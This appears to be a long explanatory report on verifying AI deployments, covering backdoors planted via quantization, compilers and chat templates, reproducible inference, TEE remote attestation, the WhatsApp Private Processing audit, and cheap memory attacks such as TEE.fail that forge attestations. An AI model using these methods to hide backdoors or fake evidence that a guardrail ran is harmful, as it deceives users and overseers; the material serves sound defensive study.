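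### Models that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can use rounding to hide a model's misbehavior. If a quantizer rounds to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models produce the same quantized one. An attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves when quantized, then adjust the full-precision weights, without changing their rounded values, until the full-precision model behaves well. A laboratory that tests the full-precision release would find nothing wrong.

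Researchers have demonstrated this attack against language models. Liu and Tsai cite work by Egashira and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, including *Mind the Gap*, which targets the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to use its published code on a small model did not produce a working attack, so the method may take some effort to transfer. They say rebuilding cannot detect such attacks, because correctly quantizing the malicious weights reproduces the malicious file exactly.

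Some proposed defences change how the quantizer rounds, which can disrupt the hidden behaviour. But the resulting file no longer matches a standard rebuild, so a hash check will fail unless the publisher also discloses the new rounding method. The simplest precaution is to run the safety tests on the quantized file that will be deployed. This removes the attacker's main advantage, though the tests could still miss misbehaviour that also needs a rare trigger.

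### Backdoors from the compiler

An attacker can also insert a backdoor when a model is compiled, much as Thompson described for ordinary programs. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, to add a small trigger detector to a model during compilation. The compiled model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the detector finds the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

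In tests on image and text classifiers, the attack worked every time and caused no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. One was a text classifier that flags harmful content, as many guardrails do. It correctly flagged a threat to blow up buses and train stations, but passed a similar threat in which the word "and" appeared at particular intervals. That pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to trigger the attack.

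An audit of the weights or the training data cannot find this backdoor, because the compiler adds it afterwards without changing the weights. The group's summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, concludes that a user needs assurance about the whole chain, including the software tools used to compile the model. Inspecting the compiled program is possible but laborious. In one model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section of decompiled code, and an attacker could remove the function names that made those lines stand out.

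One defence Clifford and colleagues considered is to run each input twice, once with a little random noise added, and be suspicious if the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. They also considered reading the compiler's source line by line, which helps only if the user's copy was built from that source. They advise people who run safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. A user with a clean copy of the compiler can avoid the backdoor by recompiling the model herself.

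*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works with an untampered compiler, so recompiling with a clean one does not help. The attack exploits the tiny rounding differences that appear when a compiler rearranges a model's calculations. The attacker trains the model so that, when the trigger is present, these differences push certain internal values over a threshold in the compiled version but not in the original. The later layers then react to those values. The model behaves well when the user downloads it, and she creates the backdoor by compiling it with official software.

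The experiments covered six image classifiers and three compilers, on both CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four published backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger's success rate ranged from 96.6% to 100% in individual results, though the abstract reports it as 100%. On four text classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, it reached 99%.

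The attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. An attack aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor succeeded 99.8% of the time there, but only at chance level on five other combinations. An auditor therefore has to test the model in the compiled form and on the kind of hardware that will be used to serve it. Even then, the auditor may not find the trigger, and many detectors need access to model internals that a compiled version does not provide.

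Chen and colleagues also searched for naturally occurring triggers in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, using images as inputs. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different label from the original at least 80% of the time. This result is weaker than the one for planted backdoors because the patterns were large and the search started from images for which the model rates two labels almost equally, so a tiny rounding difference can change the label. Still, it shows that compilation can change the decisions of models that nobody has tampered with.

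Further training weakened the planted attack but did not remove it. In three models, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, while clean models gave the attacker's label 10%, 10% and 1% of the time. A mathematical proof that compilation preserves a model's decisions would be better, but existing verification tools mostly look for logical errors and do not handle rounding differences.

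All of these compiler experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and none tested a language model that writes text or operates tools. The invoice company should therefore worry more about the compiler for its email classifier than for the model that drives its agent. For the agent's model, the demonstrated risks come from quantization and from the text placed around the user's messages.

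### Chat templates

A language model reads a single stream of text, so the serving software uses a chat template to convert a conversation into that form. The template is a short program, often written in Jinja, the same language as Grok's published prompts. It marks where each message begins and who wrote it, and it can add text of its own. A GGUF file stores the template alongside the weights.

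Whoever controls the template can change what the model reads without altering its weights. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 papers that report planting backdoors this way, without any training. In the invoice agent, an altered template could add an instruction to trust the sender whenever a certain supplier's name appears. The user would not see the instruction in her conversation, and an audit of the weights would not detect it.

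If the developer signs all the released files, the signature covers the original template but not the copy inside a quantized file that somebody else made. Liu and Tsai's rebuilding trial would not have caught an altered template, because they compared only the weights, and the template is in a different part of the file. They recommend including the template in the quantizer's signed list.

The template in the quantized file is readable, so a customer who has the file can extract the template and compare it with the developer's original. Any differences may be legitimate fixes, and they are usually short enough for a programmer to understand.

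### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Once the company has checked its files, a verifier can send the running system a prompt and compare the answer with her own copy's, but the answers may differ even if the models are identical. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They score every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. Even then, researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers when they ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

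Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that results vary because the number of requests a server handles at once keeps changing. Many programmers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parts of a graphics processor finish their work. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the batch size affects how the processor divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a processor that has two computing units. With one request, the units share its sum and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four, each unit takes whole sums and adds a + b + c + d from left to right, so the rounding can differ.

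The differences are small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size moved those numbers by at most about 10<sup>−7</sup> at 32-bit precision and 10<sup>−4</sup> at 16-bit precision on a graphics processor, although one type of 8-bit quantization produced changes of up to 0.03. In a language model, such a change can alter which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, and the rest of the answer can then diverge.

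Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the hardware, software and batch size stayed the same. This held regardless of what the other requests in the batch contained. The exceptions were a few quantized models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

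### What deterministic serving costs

Operators can remove the variation with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on the graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers adopted the kernels that Thinking Machines Lab had released for use in their widely used serving program.

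A fixed order is often slower. Cankaya puts the loss from the lab's kernels at about 20% of throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%, and in one test the time to generate the next token for 32 users rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. The slowdown can also affect users who did not ask for deterministic answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, throughput for the whole batch dropped by 56%.

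Newer methods slow serving less. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always run a batch of the same size when generating text, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6, still about 1.7 times as long as ordinary serving. *MarginGate* (2026) proposes rechecking only the tokens whose leading candidates have close scores, since rounding is unlikely to affect the others. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and claims they add very little overhead, so the large slowdowns may be due more to immature software than to a permanent limitation.

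Deterministic serving makes answers repeatable on a given setup. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove holds only while the weights, hardware, software versions and division of work between processors stay the same, so a verifier with a different graphics processor may get a different answer than the company did, even if the company is honest.

### Recomputing an answer

Cankaya's approach lets the company keep its fast kernels as long as it records what a verifier needs to repeat the calculation:

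- the model of graphics processor
- the exact weights, in their quantized form
- how the company divided the work between processors
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the last adds one number per step. The company also saves a hash of some of the model's internal values from late in the calculation. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares hashes. Because rounding depends on the hardware and software, a match also confirms the company's account of both.

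The verifier does not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, and tested it on a Qwen model with four billion weights. For one of the model's more complicated components, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The program does not yet handle some of NVIDIA's proprietary kernels for short prompts, or the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

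Recomputing every answer would cost about as much as running the service, so a verifier would check a random sample. If 0.1% of a company's records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including at least one. Cankaya's figures suggest that some 30 server processors could do this many checks a day at typical prompt lengths. This protects well against a company that cheats regularly, but if only one record in a million were false, the same sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including it.

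Karvonen and colleagues describe a method for verifiers who cannot match every detail. The company and the verifier agree on the seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through her own copy of the model. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, because she can process all the tokens at once. At each position she checks whether her copy would have picked the same token and, if not, how close the two tokens' scores were.

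In these tests, honest companies' outputs matched the verifier's on more than 98% of tokens, and the mismatches were usually near ties between candidate tokens. The verifier could detect a secret switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and a slight increase in randomness was hard to detect in one model when the company and the verifier used different graphics processors. The method works without the company's cooperation if the weights are public and the service lets users turn randomness off.

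With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not need the weights, but such proofs are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus a similar amount of time for preparation.

Recomputation also requires the complete prompt. The invoice company's agent runs on public weights, but its system prompt is secret, so a customer cannot repeat the agent's calculations. An auditor who sees the prompt in confidence could repeat them for her. The customer already has the emails, so she can check the email classifier herself if the company publishes the classifier's weights and the recorded score for each email.

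## Proving what code is running on someone else's computer

An auditor can recompute the invoice agent's answers to confirm which model wrote them, but not to learn what else the company's server did, such as whether it sent each payment through the guardrail. In remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement that gives evidence about the running program, and the customer can check that statement from her own computer.

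### How the protocol works

Remote attestation needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), the same kind of isolated area that attested builds use. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a physical one. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read and alter everything inside them. SEV-SNP prevents this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory and tracking which memory belongs to which machine.

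Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, set out the sequence for SGX, and other TEEs follow a similar one. If the invoice company ran its guardrail in a TEE, a customer's computer could check it like this:

1. The company loads the guardrail into the TEE, and the hardware hashes the loaded code. This hash is the measurement.
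2. The customer's computer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The guardrail creates a pair of keys for an encrypted connection and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
4. The hardware produces a report containing the measurement, the patch level of its built-in software (its firmware), and a hash of the nonce and the public key. It signs the report with an attestation key that nobody else should have.
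5. The customer's computer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificates, that the nonce is the one it sent, that the patch level is recent enough, and that the measurement equals the reference value, the hash it expects.
6. If every check succeeds, her computer uses the public key to open the encrypted connection.

Each item in the report prevents a particular kind of cheating. Without the nonce, the company could save a report made while it was running the right program and resend it after switching to another. Without the public key, it could get a genuine report from one machine and answer the customer from a different one. The patch level matters because old firmware may have known flaws that let an attacker forge reports.

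A launch measurement covers only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, but the guardrail may be loaded later as a container image. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to extend the check. The company gives the virtual machine a policy that lists the hashes of the images it may run, and the signed report includes a hash of the policy. The customer then checks that the launch measurement matches the software that enforces the policy, that the policy's hash matches the policy she expects, and that the image hash in the policy matches the guardrail image she rebuilt.

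Linux can also record files as a running machine opens them. It adds each file's hash to a log and updates a protected register:

new register value = H(old register value, file hash)

Here H is the hash function. The operating system can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so if someone later deletes a log entry, the log will no longer match the register. But the log records only which files the machine opened, so if an attacker exploits a bug to take over the guardrail while it is running, the measurements may not change.

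### Who still has to be trusted

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that it protects the environment a program runs in, not the program itself. A customer who has completed all the checks no longer has to trust the server's administrators or its hypervisor, but she still depends on several others and on the cryptography.

| Who | What she trusts them to do |
|---|---|
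| Chip maker | Design the hardware and firmware soundly, and certify only genuine attestation keys |
| Whoever holds the machine | Not tamper with the processor or memory |
| Source of the reference value | Supply the hash of a program that does what the company claims |
| Authors and reviewers of the program | Leave no flaw that an attacker can exploit from outside the TEE |
| Maker of the checking software | Carry out the checks and stop if one fails |

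Requiring trust in whoever holds the machine is awkward because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* points out, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too. The security model therefore assumes that this company might attack through software but would never open the case and attach a device to the memory.

### Where the reference value comes from

Published source code matters most when the customer needs a reference value to compare with the measurement a server reports. If the guardrail's build is reproducible, she can read the source, build it, and calculate the measurement that a server running that code should report. If the server reports the same measurement, she can conclude that it loaded the code she read. If the company publishes only the compiled program, she can still calculate the measurement, but she has to work out what the program does from machine instructions.

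The invoice company keeps its harness private, so it can give her only a hash of it. Attestation would then prove that the server is running a program with that hash. She would notice if the company replaced the harness without telling her, but she could not tell from the hash whether the harness has a second route to the bank.

In 2004, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble objected that a program's hash identifies the program but guarantees nothing about what it does, as Imamura summarises their argument. They proposed property-based attestation, in which a machine proves that its software has some property the other party cares about. In the schemes that followed, somebody still had to inspect each approved program. An inspector's certificate proves only that the inspector signed it, not that they inspected the program.

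### Attesting an audit of private code

Imamura's alternative replaces the human inspector with audit software running in a TEE. The developer obtains two certificates and sends them to the verifier:

- A build certificate states that source code with hash *h* produced a program with measurement *m*.
- An audit certificate states that source code with hash *h*, audited with certain published settings, gave certain results.

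The running server then attests that its measurement is *m*. The verifier checks that this measurement matches the one in the build certificate and that both certificates give the same source hash and build settings. She can then conclude that the audited source produced the running program, without seeing the source or the program. The software that issues the certificates must be public so that she can calculate its reference values herself.

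The audit might use fuzzing (feeding the program large numbers of unusual inputs), an automatic scanner, an AI reviewer or a mathematical proof. It can also certify how private weights score on a test, which is one route to attested safety tests. Imamura's prototype only runs Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python code, inside SGX and produces a signed certificate of the results. It does not include the attested build or the verifier's side.

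The certificates do not show how many audits were run, so the developer can disclose only the favourable ones. If a fuzzing run has a 90% chance of finding a particular flaw, a developer who repeats it 22 times with different random inputs has about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require. For fuzzing, the verifier should also choose the seed for the random inputs. Otherwise, the developer could rerun the required audit until it came out clean.

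A corrupt tool is harder to guard against. If the scanner ignores certain files, the hardware will sign the false result, just as it would sign a build made with Thompson's compiler. Imamura answers that outsiders can inspect the public tools. Inspection should catch a dishonest scanner, but checking the compiler would also require diverse double-compiling.

The value of the certificate also depends on what the audit checks. The invoice company's harness could pass Bandit and still let some payments bypass the guardrail. An AI reviewer could check for such bypasses, but the developer would know its model and prompt and could keep rewriting the code until the reviewer missed them. A proof that every payment passes through the guardrail would be far stronger evidence, if the harness is simple enough to allow one.

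### Public logs of permitted software

Few people will rebuild a program before sending a message, so some services use a public log. The provider adds the measurement of each release to this log, which is meant to be permanent, and the user's app sends data only to a server whose attested measurement is in it. The app cannot judge whether the software is safe, but the log lets researchers find out what has been running and examine it. A provider that wanted to spy on one person would have to list the altered software in the same public log.

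Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, works this way. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple promised to publish the software image for every production release, provided a tool for running these images on a Mac, and released the source code of some security components. Researchers can study the compiled software, but they cannot rebuild the whole system from source. Apple also designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the iPhone software that does the checking, so users depend on Apple for nearly everything in the table of trusted parties.

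WhatsApp's Private Processing spreads that trust among more companies. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but features such as AI summaries need more computing power than a phone has. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises an environment where "no one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access" the messages. The most detailed outside account is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), which reports on a review that Meta commissioned from the security company Trail of Bits.

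A request for a summary passes through these stages:

1. The app sends the encrypted request to a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's internet address. This makes it harder for Meta to steer a chosen person to a compromised server.
2. The app checks the attestation of a coordinating virtual machine, which runs on an AMD processor. It also checks for a signed proof from Cloudflare, a third company, that the machine's measurement is in the log.
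3. The coordinating machine makes similar checks on two others, one that runs the language model and one that checks its output. Both also use NVIDIA graphics processors with their own protected mode.
4. The summary returns to the phone through the encrypted connection, and the servers are designed to keep no copy of the messages.

Outsiders can inspect some of these parts much more closely than others.

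| Part of Private Processing | What an unaffiliated researcher can inspect |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine images | Measurements in the log, and the compiled images that Meta planned to release |
| Source code | Some components, such as vLLM, the open-source program that runs the model |
| Model weights and prompts | Only hashes; contracted reviewers see the contents under a confidentiality agreement |
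| AMD processors | Hashes of their certificates in a log |

The log itself relies on Cloudflare. Hess and colleagues found that its entries were not mathematically linked, so if Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show different histories to different people. The usual remedy is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that two people can check that their entire histories match by comparing the latest hash. Meta had not made this change when the review ended, and replied that cheating would require two separate companies to cooperate.

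Both services guarantee privacy, not safety. Private Processing has a kind of safety mechanism, a machine that checks the model's output, and attestation can show that this machine is running logged software. But its model is private, so the public cannot test what the machine lets through. The privacy guarantee also limits how Meta can look for misuse. Nobody at Meta can read the conversations afterwards, so any check on their content has to run inside the TEE or on the user's phone.

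### What the WhatsApp audit found

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks reviewing the system in February 2025, before its launch. They had the source code and access to the machines, and they assumed that the attacker might be a Meta engineer. They found 28 issues and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits published the full report in August 2025 and a shorter account in April 2026. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a separate audit that began in late January 2025. heise online's *Writing Help* counts another 21 findings from that audit.

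| High-severity issue | What an insider could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after measurement | Run extra code inside the TEE | Accept only a fixed list of settings, with restricted characters |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | Read and change protected memory during start-up | Check the tables against a hash that the measurement covers |
| Unverified patch level | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as current | Compare the reported level with AMD's certificate |
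| Replayable attestations | Reuse a stolen key and its report indefinitely | Include a random value from each connection in the report |
| Log's name not checked | Use software listed only in an unmonitored test log | Accept entries only from approved logs |
| Graphics processor not checked | Insert a fake processor that records messages | Verify NVIDIA's attestation before starting the service |
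| Any AMD chip accepted | Forge reports with a key taken from a chip elsewhere | Partial: log the certificates of the chips in use |
| Images that outsiders cannot rebuild | Hide a change in the compiled software | Partial: control and record the internal build |

The settings problem shows how a valid attestation can accompany malicious code. When a virtual machine started, it read a disk of settings that the measurement did not cover. One setting, `LD_PRELOAD`, tells Linux to load an extra library into a program. A Meta engineer could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as one of the files that hold proofs from the public log, and used the setting to load it without changing the measurement. The repaired machine accepts only certain settings, with values of at most 50 characters that contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

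The hardware tables (ACPI tables) list a computer's devices for the operating system and can include small programs for it to run. The hypervisor supplied these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. The consultants wrote a table describing a fake device and used it to put a value they chose into the virtual machine's memory. Meta switched to a different start-up program, which checks the tables against an expected hash. That hash is now part of the measurement, so an insider can't alter it unnoticed.

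An attacker who has taken over the firmware can put any patch level in a report. AMD's certificate for the signing key also states a patch level, and the attacker can't forge that or obtain the key for a newer level. WhatsApp's app had relied on the patch level in the report, but it now checks that this matches the one in the certificate.

WhatsApp's attestations also lacked a nonce, so an attacker could keep using a report after a brief break-in. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and extract the private key with a malicious memory device. They then place a computer with the stolen key and report inside Meta's network, where it can read messages on their way to the real servers. Meta fixed this by tying each report to one connection, so old reports no longer work.

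All of these were mistakes in using the TEE, not flaws in the hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says that other systems are likely to have similar problems, and that testing with deliberately bad inputs would have caught many of the ones found here. In one case, the virtual machine checked its private files against the log, but when the consultants altered a file, the main service started even though the check failed. Meta fixed this too.

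By the end of the reviews, Meta had resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. The other eight were low-severity or informational, and Meta gave reasons for leaving them. One of these eight matters more for safety than its low rating suggests. The logged hash of a set of private files, such as prompts, covered their contents but not their filenames. An insider could therefore swap one prompt for another by renaming the files, and the hash would still match. Meta replied that private files cannot run code inside the TEE. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is stolen messages, but swapping prompts could remove a safety rule without running any new code.

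The reproducibility problem also remained, because at the time of the review someone at Meta compiled the start-up program by hand and the build system fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who changes the program to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. An ordinary computer can find a malicious file that matches those 4 bytes in about 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4.3 billion, attempts. The altered program would behave normally in tests, and its measurement would go into the public log like any other.

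Meta now builds its own programs from recorded source code and checks the rest against listed hashes, which makes a malicious change harder to hide from colleagues. But when the review ended, outsiders could not rebuild the complete images, so they could not be sure the published source accounted for everything in them. They would have to search the compiled images for backdoors, which is slow and may miss a single changed instruction.

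The consultants reviewed the system at one stage of its development. They did not attempt physical attacks, but they warned that AMD's technology does not defend against the more advanced ones.

### Cheap attacks on the memory

Researchers published several such attacks in autumn 2025. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or alter the data passing between them. KU Leuven announced one called Battering RAM, which uses a device costing less than 50 euros and needs only limited physical access to the server.

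The Battering RAM attack records encrypted data and replays it later. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine on an AMD server, then started a machine with a backdoor and replayed the recording. The processor decrypted a valid measurement and signed a report that the backdoored machine was genuine, which a customer who followed every step of the protocol would have accepted.

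Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4 memory. On October 22, Keysight wrote that the attacks did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 memory or to Intel's TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD acknowledged TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 servers that also breaks TDX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

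TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. While the processor signs a report, it looks up entries in a table, and a secret number *k*, which is new for each signature, determines which ones. The attackers record the encrypted form of each entry, watch which entries the processor reads, and work out *k*. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and depends on *k*, the report's hash *h* and the secret attestation key *d*:

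*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*

Once *k* is known, anyone can solve for the key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*

(The arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number, which does not affect the argument.) One observed signature is enough. With keys from a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers could sign reports for any program running anywhere, even one with no protection.

They also passed off NVIDIA's attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a chat interface for a language model that appeared to be protected but wasn't. An AI company could use the same method to attest to a guardrail it does not run. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the processor's own attestation key.

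Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption on current processors, so the researchers expect these attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

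The manufacturers' position matches their earlier statements, and it is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server and wants to keep its data from the cloud company's administrators. The position is much less reassuring when a company uses attestation to prove its own honesty, because that company may be able to open the machine.

### When the provider owns the machines

An attacker needs to break only one processor, and it does not have to be in the data centre that serves the customers. A company could rent all its servers from a reputable cloud provider, buy one similar machine, extract its key, and use it to sign false reports. Hess and colleagues found that keys from some older AMD chips were already freely available online. A customer therefore needs evidence of where the chip is, as well as a valid signature.

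*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the cloud provider certify a separate security chip in each server. The customer can then confirm that the program is running in the provider's data centre by matching a statement from that chip with the ordinary attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly has an organisation endorse the machines it manages. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. They report that some blockchain projects are already adopting such measures.

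These methods work when the owner of the machines has no reason to help the company cheat. *Proof of Cloud* relies on cloud providers wanting to protect their reputations, and *TEE Anchor* assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the trusted organisation's machines. Imamura recommends a neutral host for attested builds and audits for the same reason. If an AI provider runs its service in its own data centres, its certificate proves only that the chip is held by the company the customer wanted to check.

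Meta is in this position with Private Processing. Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures with numbered tamper-evident seals, switches that cut the power if someone opens the case, and outside inspectors to verify new hardware. Cutting the power would erase a key that identifies the server as approved, so Meta would have to investigate before using it again. Meta began by recording which processor each server had when it joined the system, which reveals later substitutions, and by logging the processors' certificates. Outsiders can check whether a certificate is in the log or belongs to a chip with a known stolen key, but not whether somebody has tampered with the chip. Meta says a future design will let outsiders verify the servers cryptographically.

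The invoice company can solve this more easily by renting its servers from a cloud provider that gains nothing from false invoices. Its customers should still ask for proof that the attested chip is in that provider's data centre. If a provider has its own data centres, independent inspectors with regular access to the machines would have to supply the equivalent evidence.

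## A worked check: proving that a published guardrail ran

Suppose the invoice company rents its servers from Amazon and wants to prove to a customer that its guardrail checked a particular payment. Jin and colleagues built a system that can do this while keeping the agent private. They tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools, runs commands and answers people on chat services such as Telegram. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the agent's answers. The agent ran in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's kind of TEE, so a customer has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

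### One payment from start to finish

The system depends on a wrapper, a public program that contains the guardrail and handles the agent's traffic. With the invoice agent, a request to pay a $640 bill would go like this:

1. The company packs the wrapper into one file, together with a small Linux system, the libraries it needs and the guardrail's settings, such as the approval limit. Amazon's system measures this file when it loads.
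2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the company can keep its prompt secret and change it at any time.
3. The customer asks the agent to pay the bill. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to the messages it receives, the tool calls it proposes and the replies it writes. The guardrail finds the account on the approved list and the amount below the limit, and allows the payment.
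4. The agent replies that it has paid the bill. The wrapper hashes the customer's request together with this reply, and Amazon's system signs a document that contains the hash and the measurement.
5. The customer's computer checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper, and hashes the request and reply to see whether the result matches the signed hash.

If everything matches, the reply came from an agent running behind the published guardrail. The approved-account list needs a separate check, because the customer edits it after the wrapper has loaded. The wrapper could add a hash of the current list to each signed document, which would let her notice if the agent had added a payee.

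The Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues simplifies step 4 by signing a hash that covers the reply but not the question. A dishonest company could ask its own agent an innocent question, get a signed "Yes, that is safe", and present it as the answer to something else. The signed text can also differ from the reply the user sees. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the reply in the chat begins "No. You should not put the entire", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent writes its answer once for the signature and again for the user, which probably explains the difference. Both versions give the same advice here, but a user should compare the signed text with the message she received as well as checking the hash.

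Users of the demonstration ask for proof in the chat, so a company could send only those requests to the guarded agent. The invoice company's customer should therefore require proof for every payment. Even then, the company might have a second, unguarded agent with access to the same bank account. Her bank could block that agent's payments by accepting only payments signed with a key that never leaves the wrapper.

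### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering, and the checks caught every attempt.

| What they changed | What gave it away | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | The hash did not match | 100 of 100 |

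These results are expected from sound hashes and signatures, so they mainly confirm that the software runs the checks correctly. The tests did not include any attempt to get a harmful reply past an unaltered guardrail.

Running in the TEE slowed the system down because data has to pass through extra encryption and network relays, but a customer waiting for an invoice payment would hardly notice the delay. In one test, the guardrail took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42, and writing a reply took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Jin and colleagues put the average increase at 34%, although the four measurements they list range from 25% to 38% and average about 30%. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

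The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104. A Nitro enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, including its own Linux kernel, so it needs a larger machine than OpenClaw would otherwise use. The absolute increase is modest, from about $8 to $140 a month, and a company that already rents large servers would see a smaller one.

### How often the filter fails

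The guardrail in one of the tests was Llama Guard 3-8B, a Meta model that labels messages safe or unsafe. Jin and colleagues ran it on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. On unsafe messages, its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe messages. On safe messages, its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.89, so it wrongly flagged 11% of them.

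These scores reveal how many of the test messages were unsafe. If *u* is the unsafe share, the filter correctly flags 0.54*u* of all messages and wrongly flags 0.11(1 − *u*). Its precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

0.54*u* / (0.54*u* + 0.11(1 − *u*)) = 0.59

Solving this gives *u* ≈ 0.227, or about 227 unsafe messages in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
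|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 123 | 104 | 227 |
| Safe | 85 | 688 | 773 |

The filter missed 46% of the 227 unsafe messages, or about 104. Each miss could still have a valid proof, because the filter ran but misclassified the message.

Most services receive a much smaller share of unsafe messages than this test set contains. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would catch about five, miss about five and wrongly flag 109 safe ones. A second guardrail, the fact-checking tool Loki, rejected 39% of true answers, and about a quarter of the answers it accepted were false.

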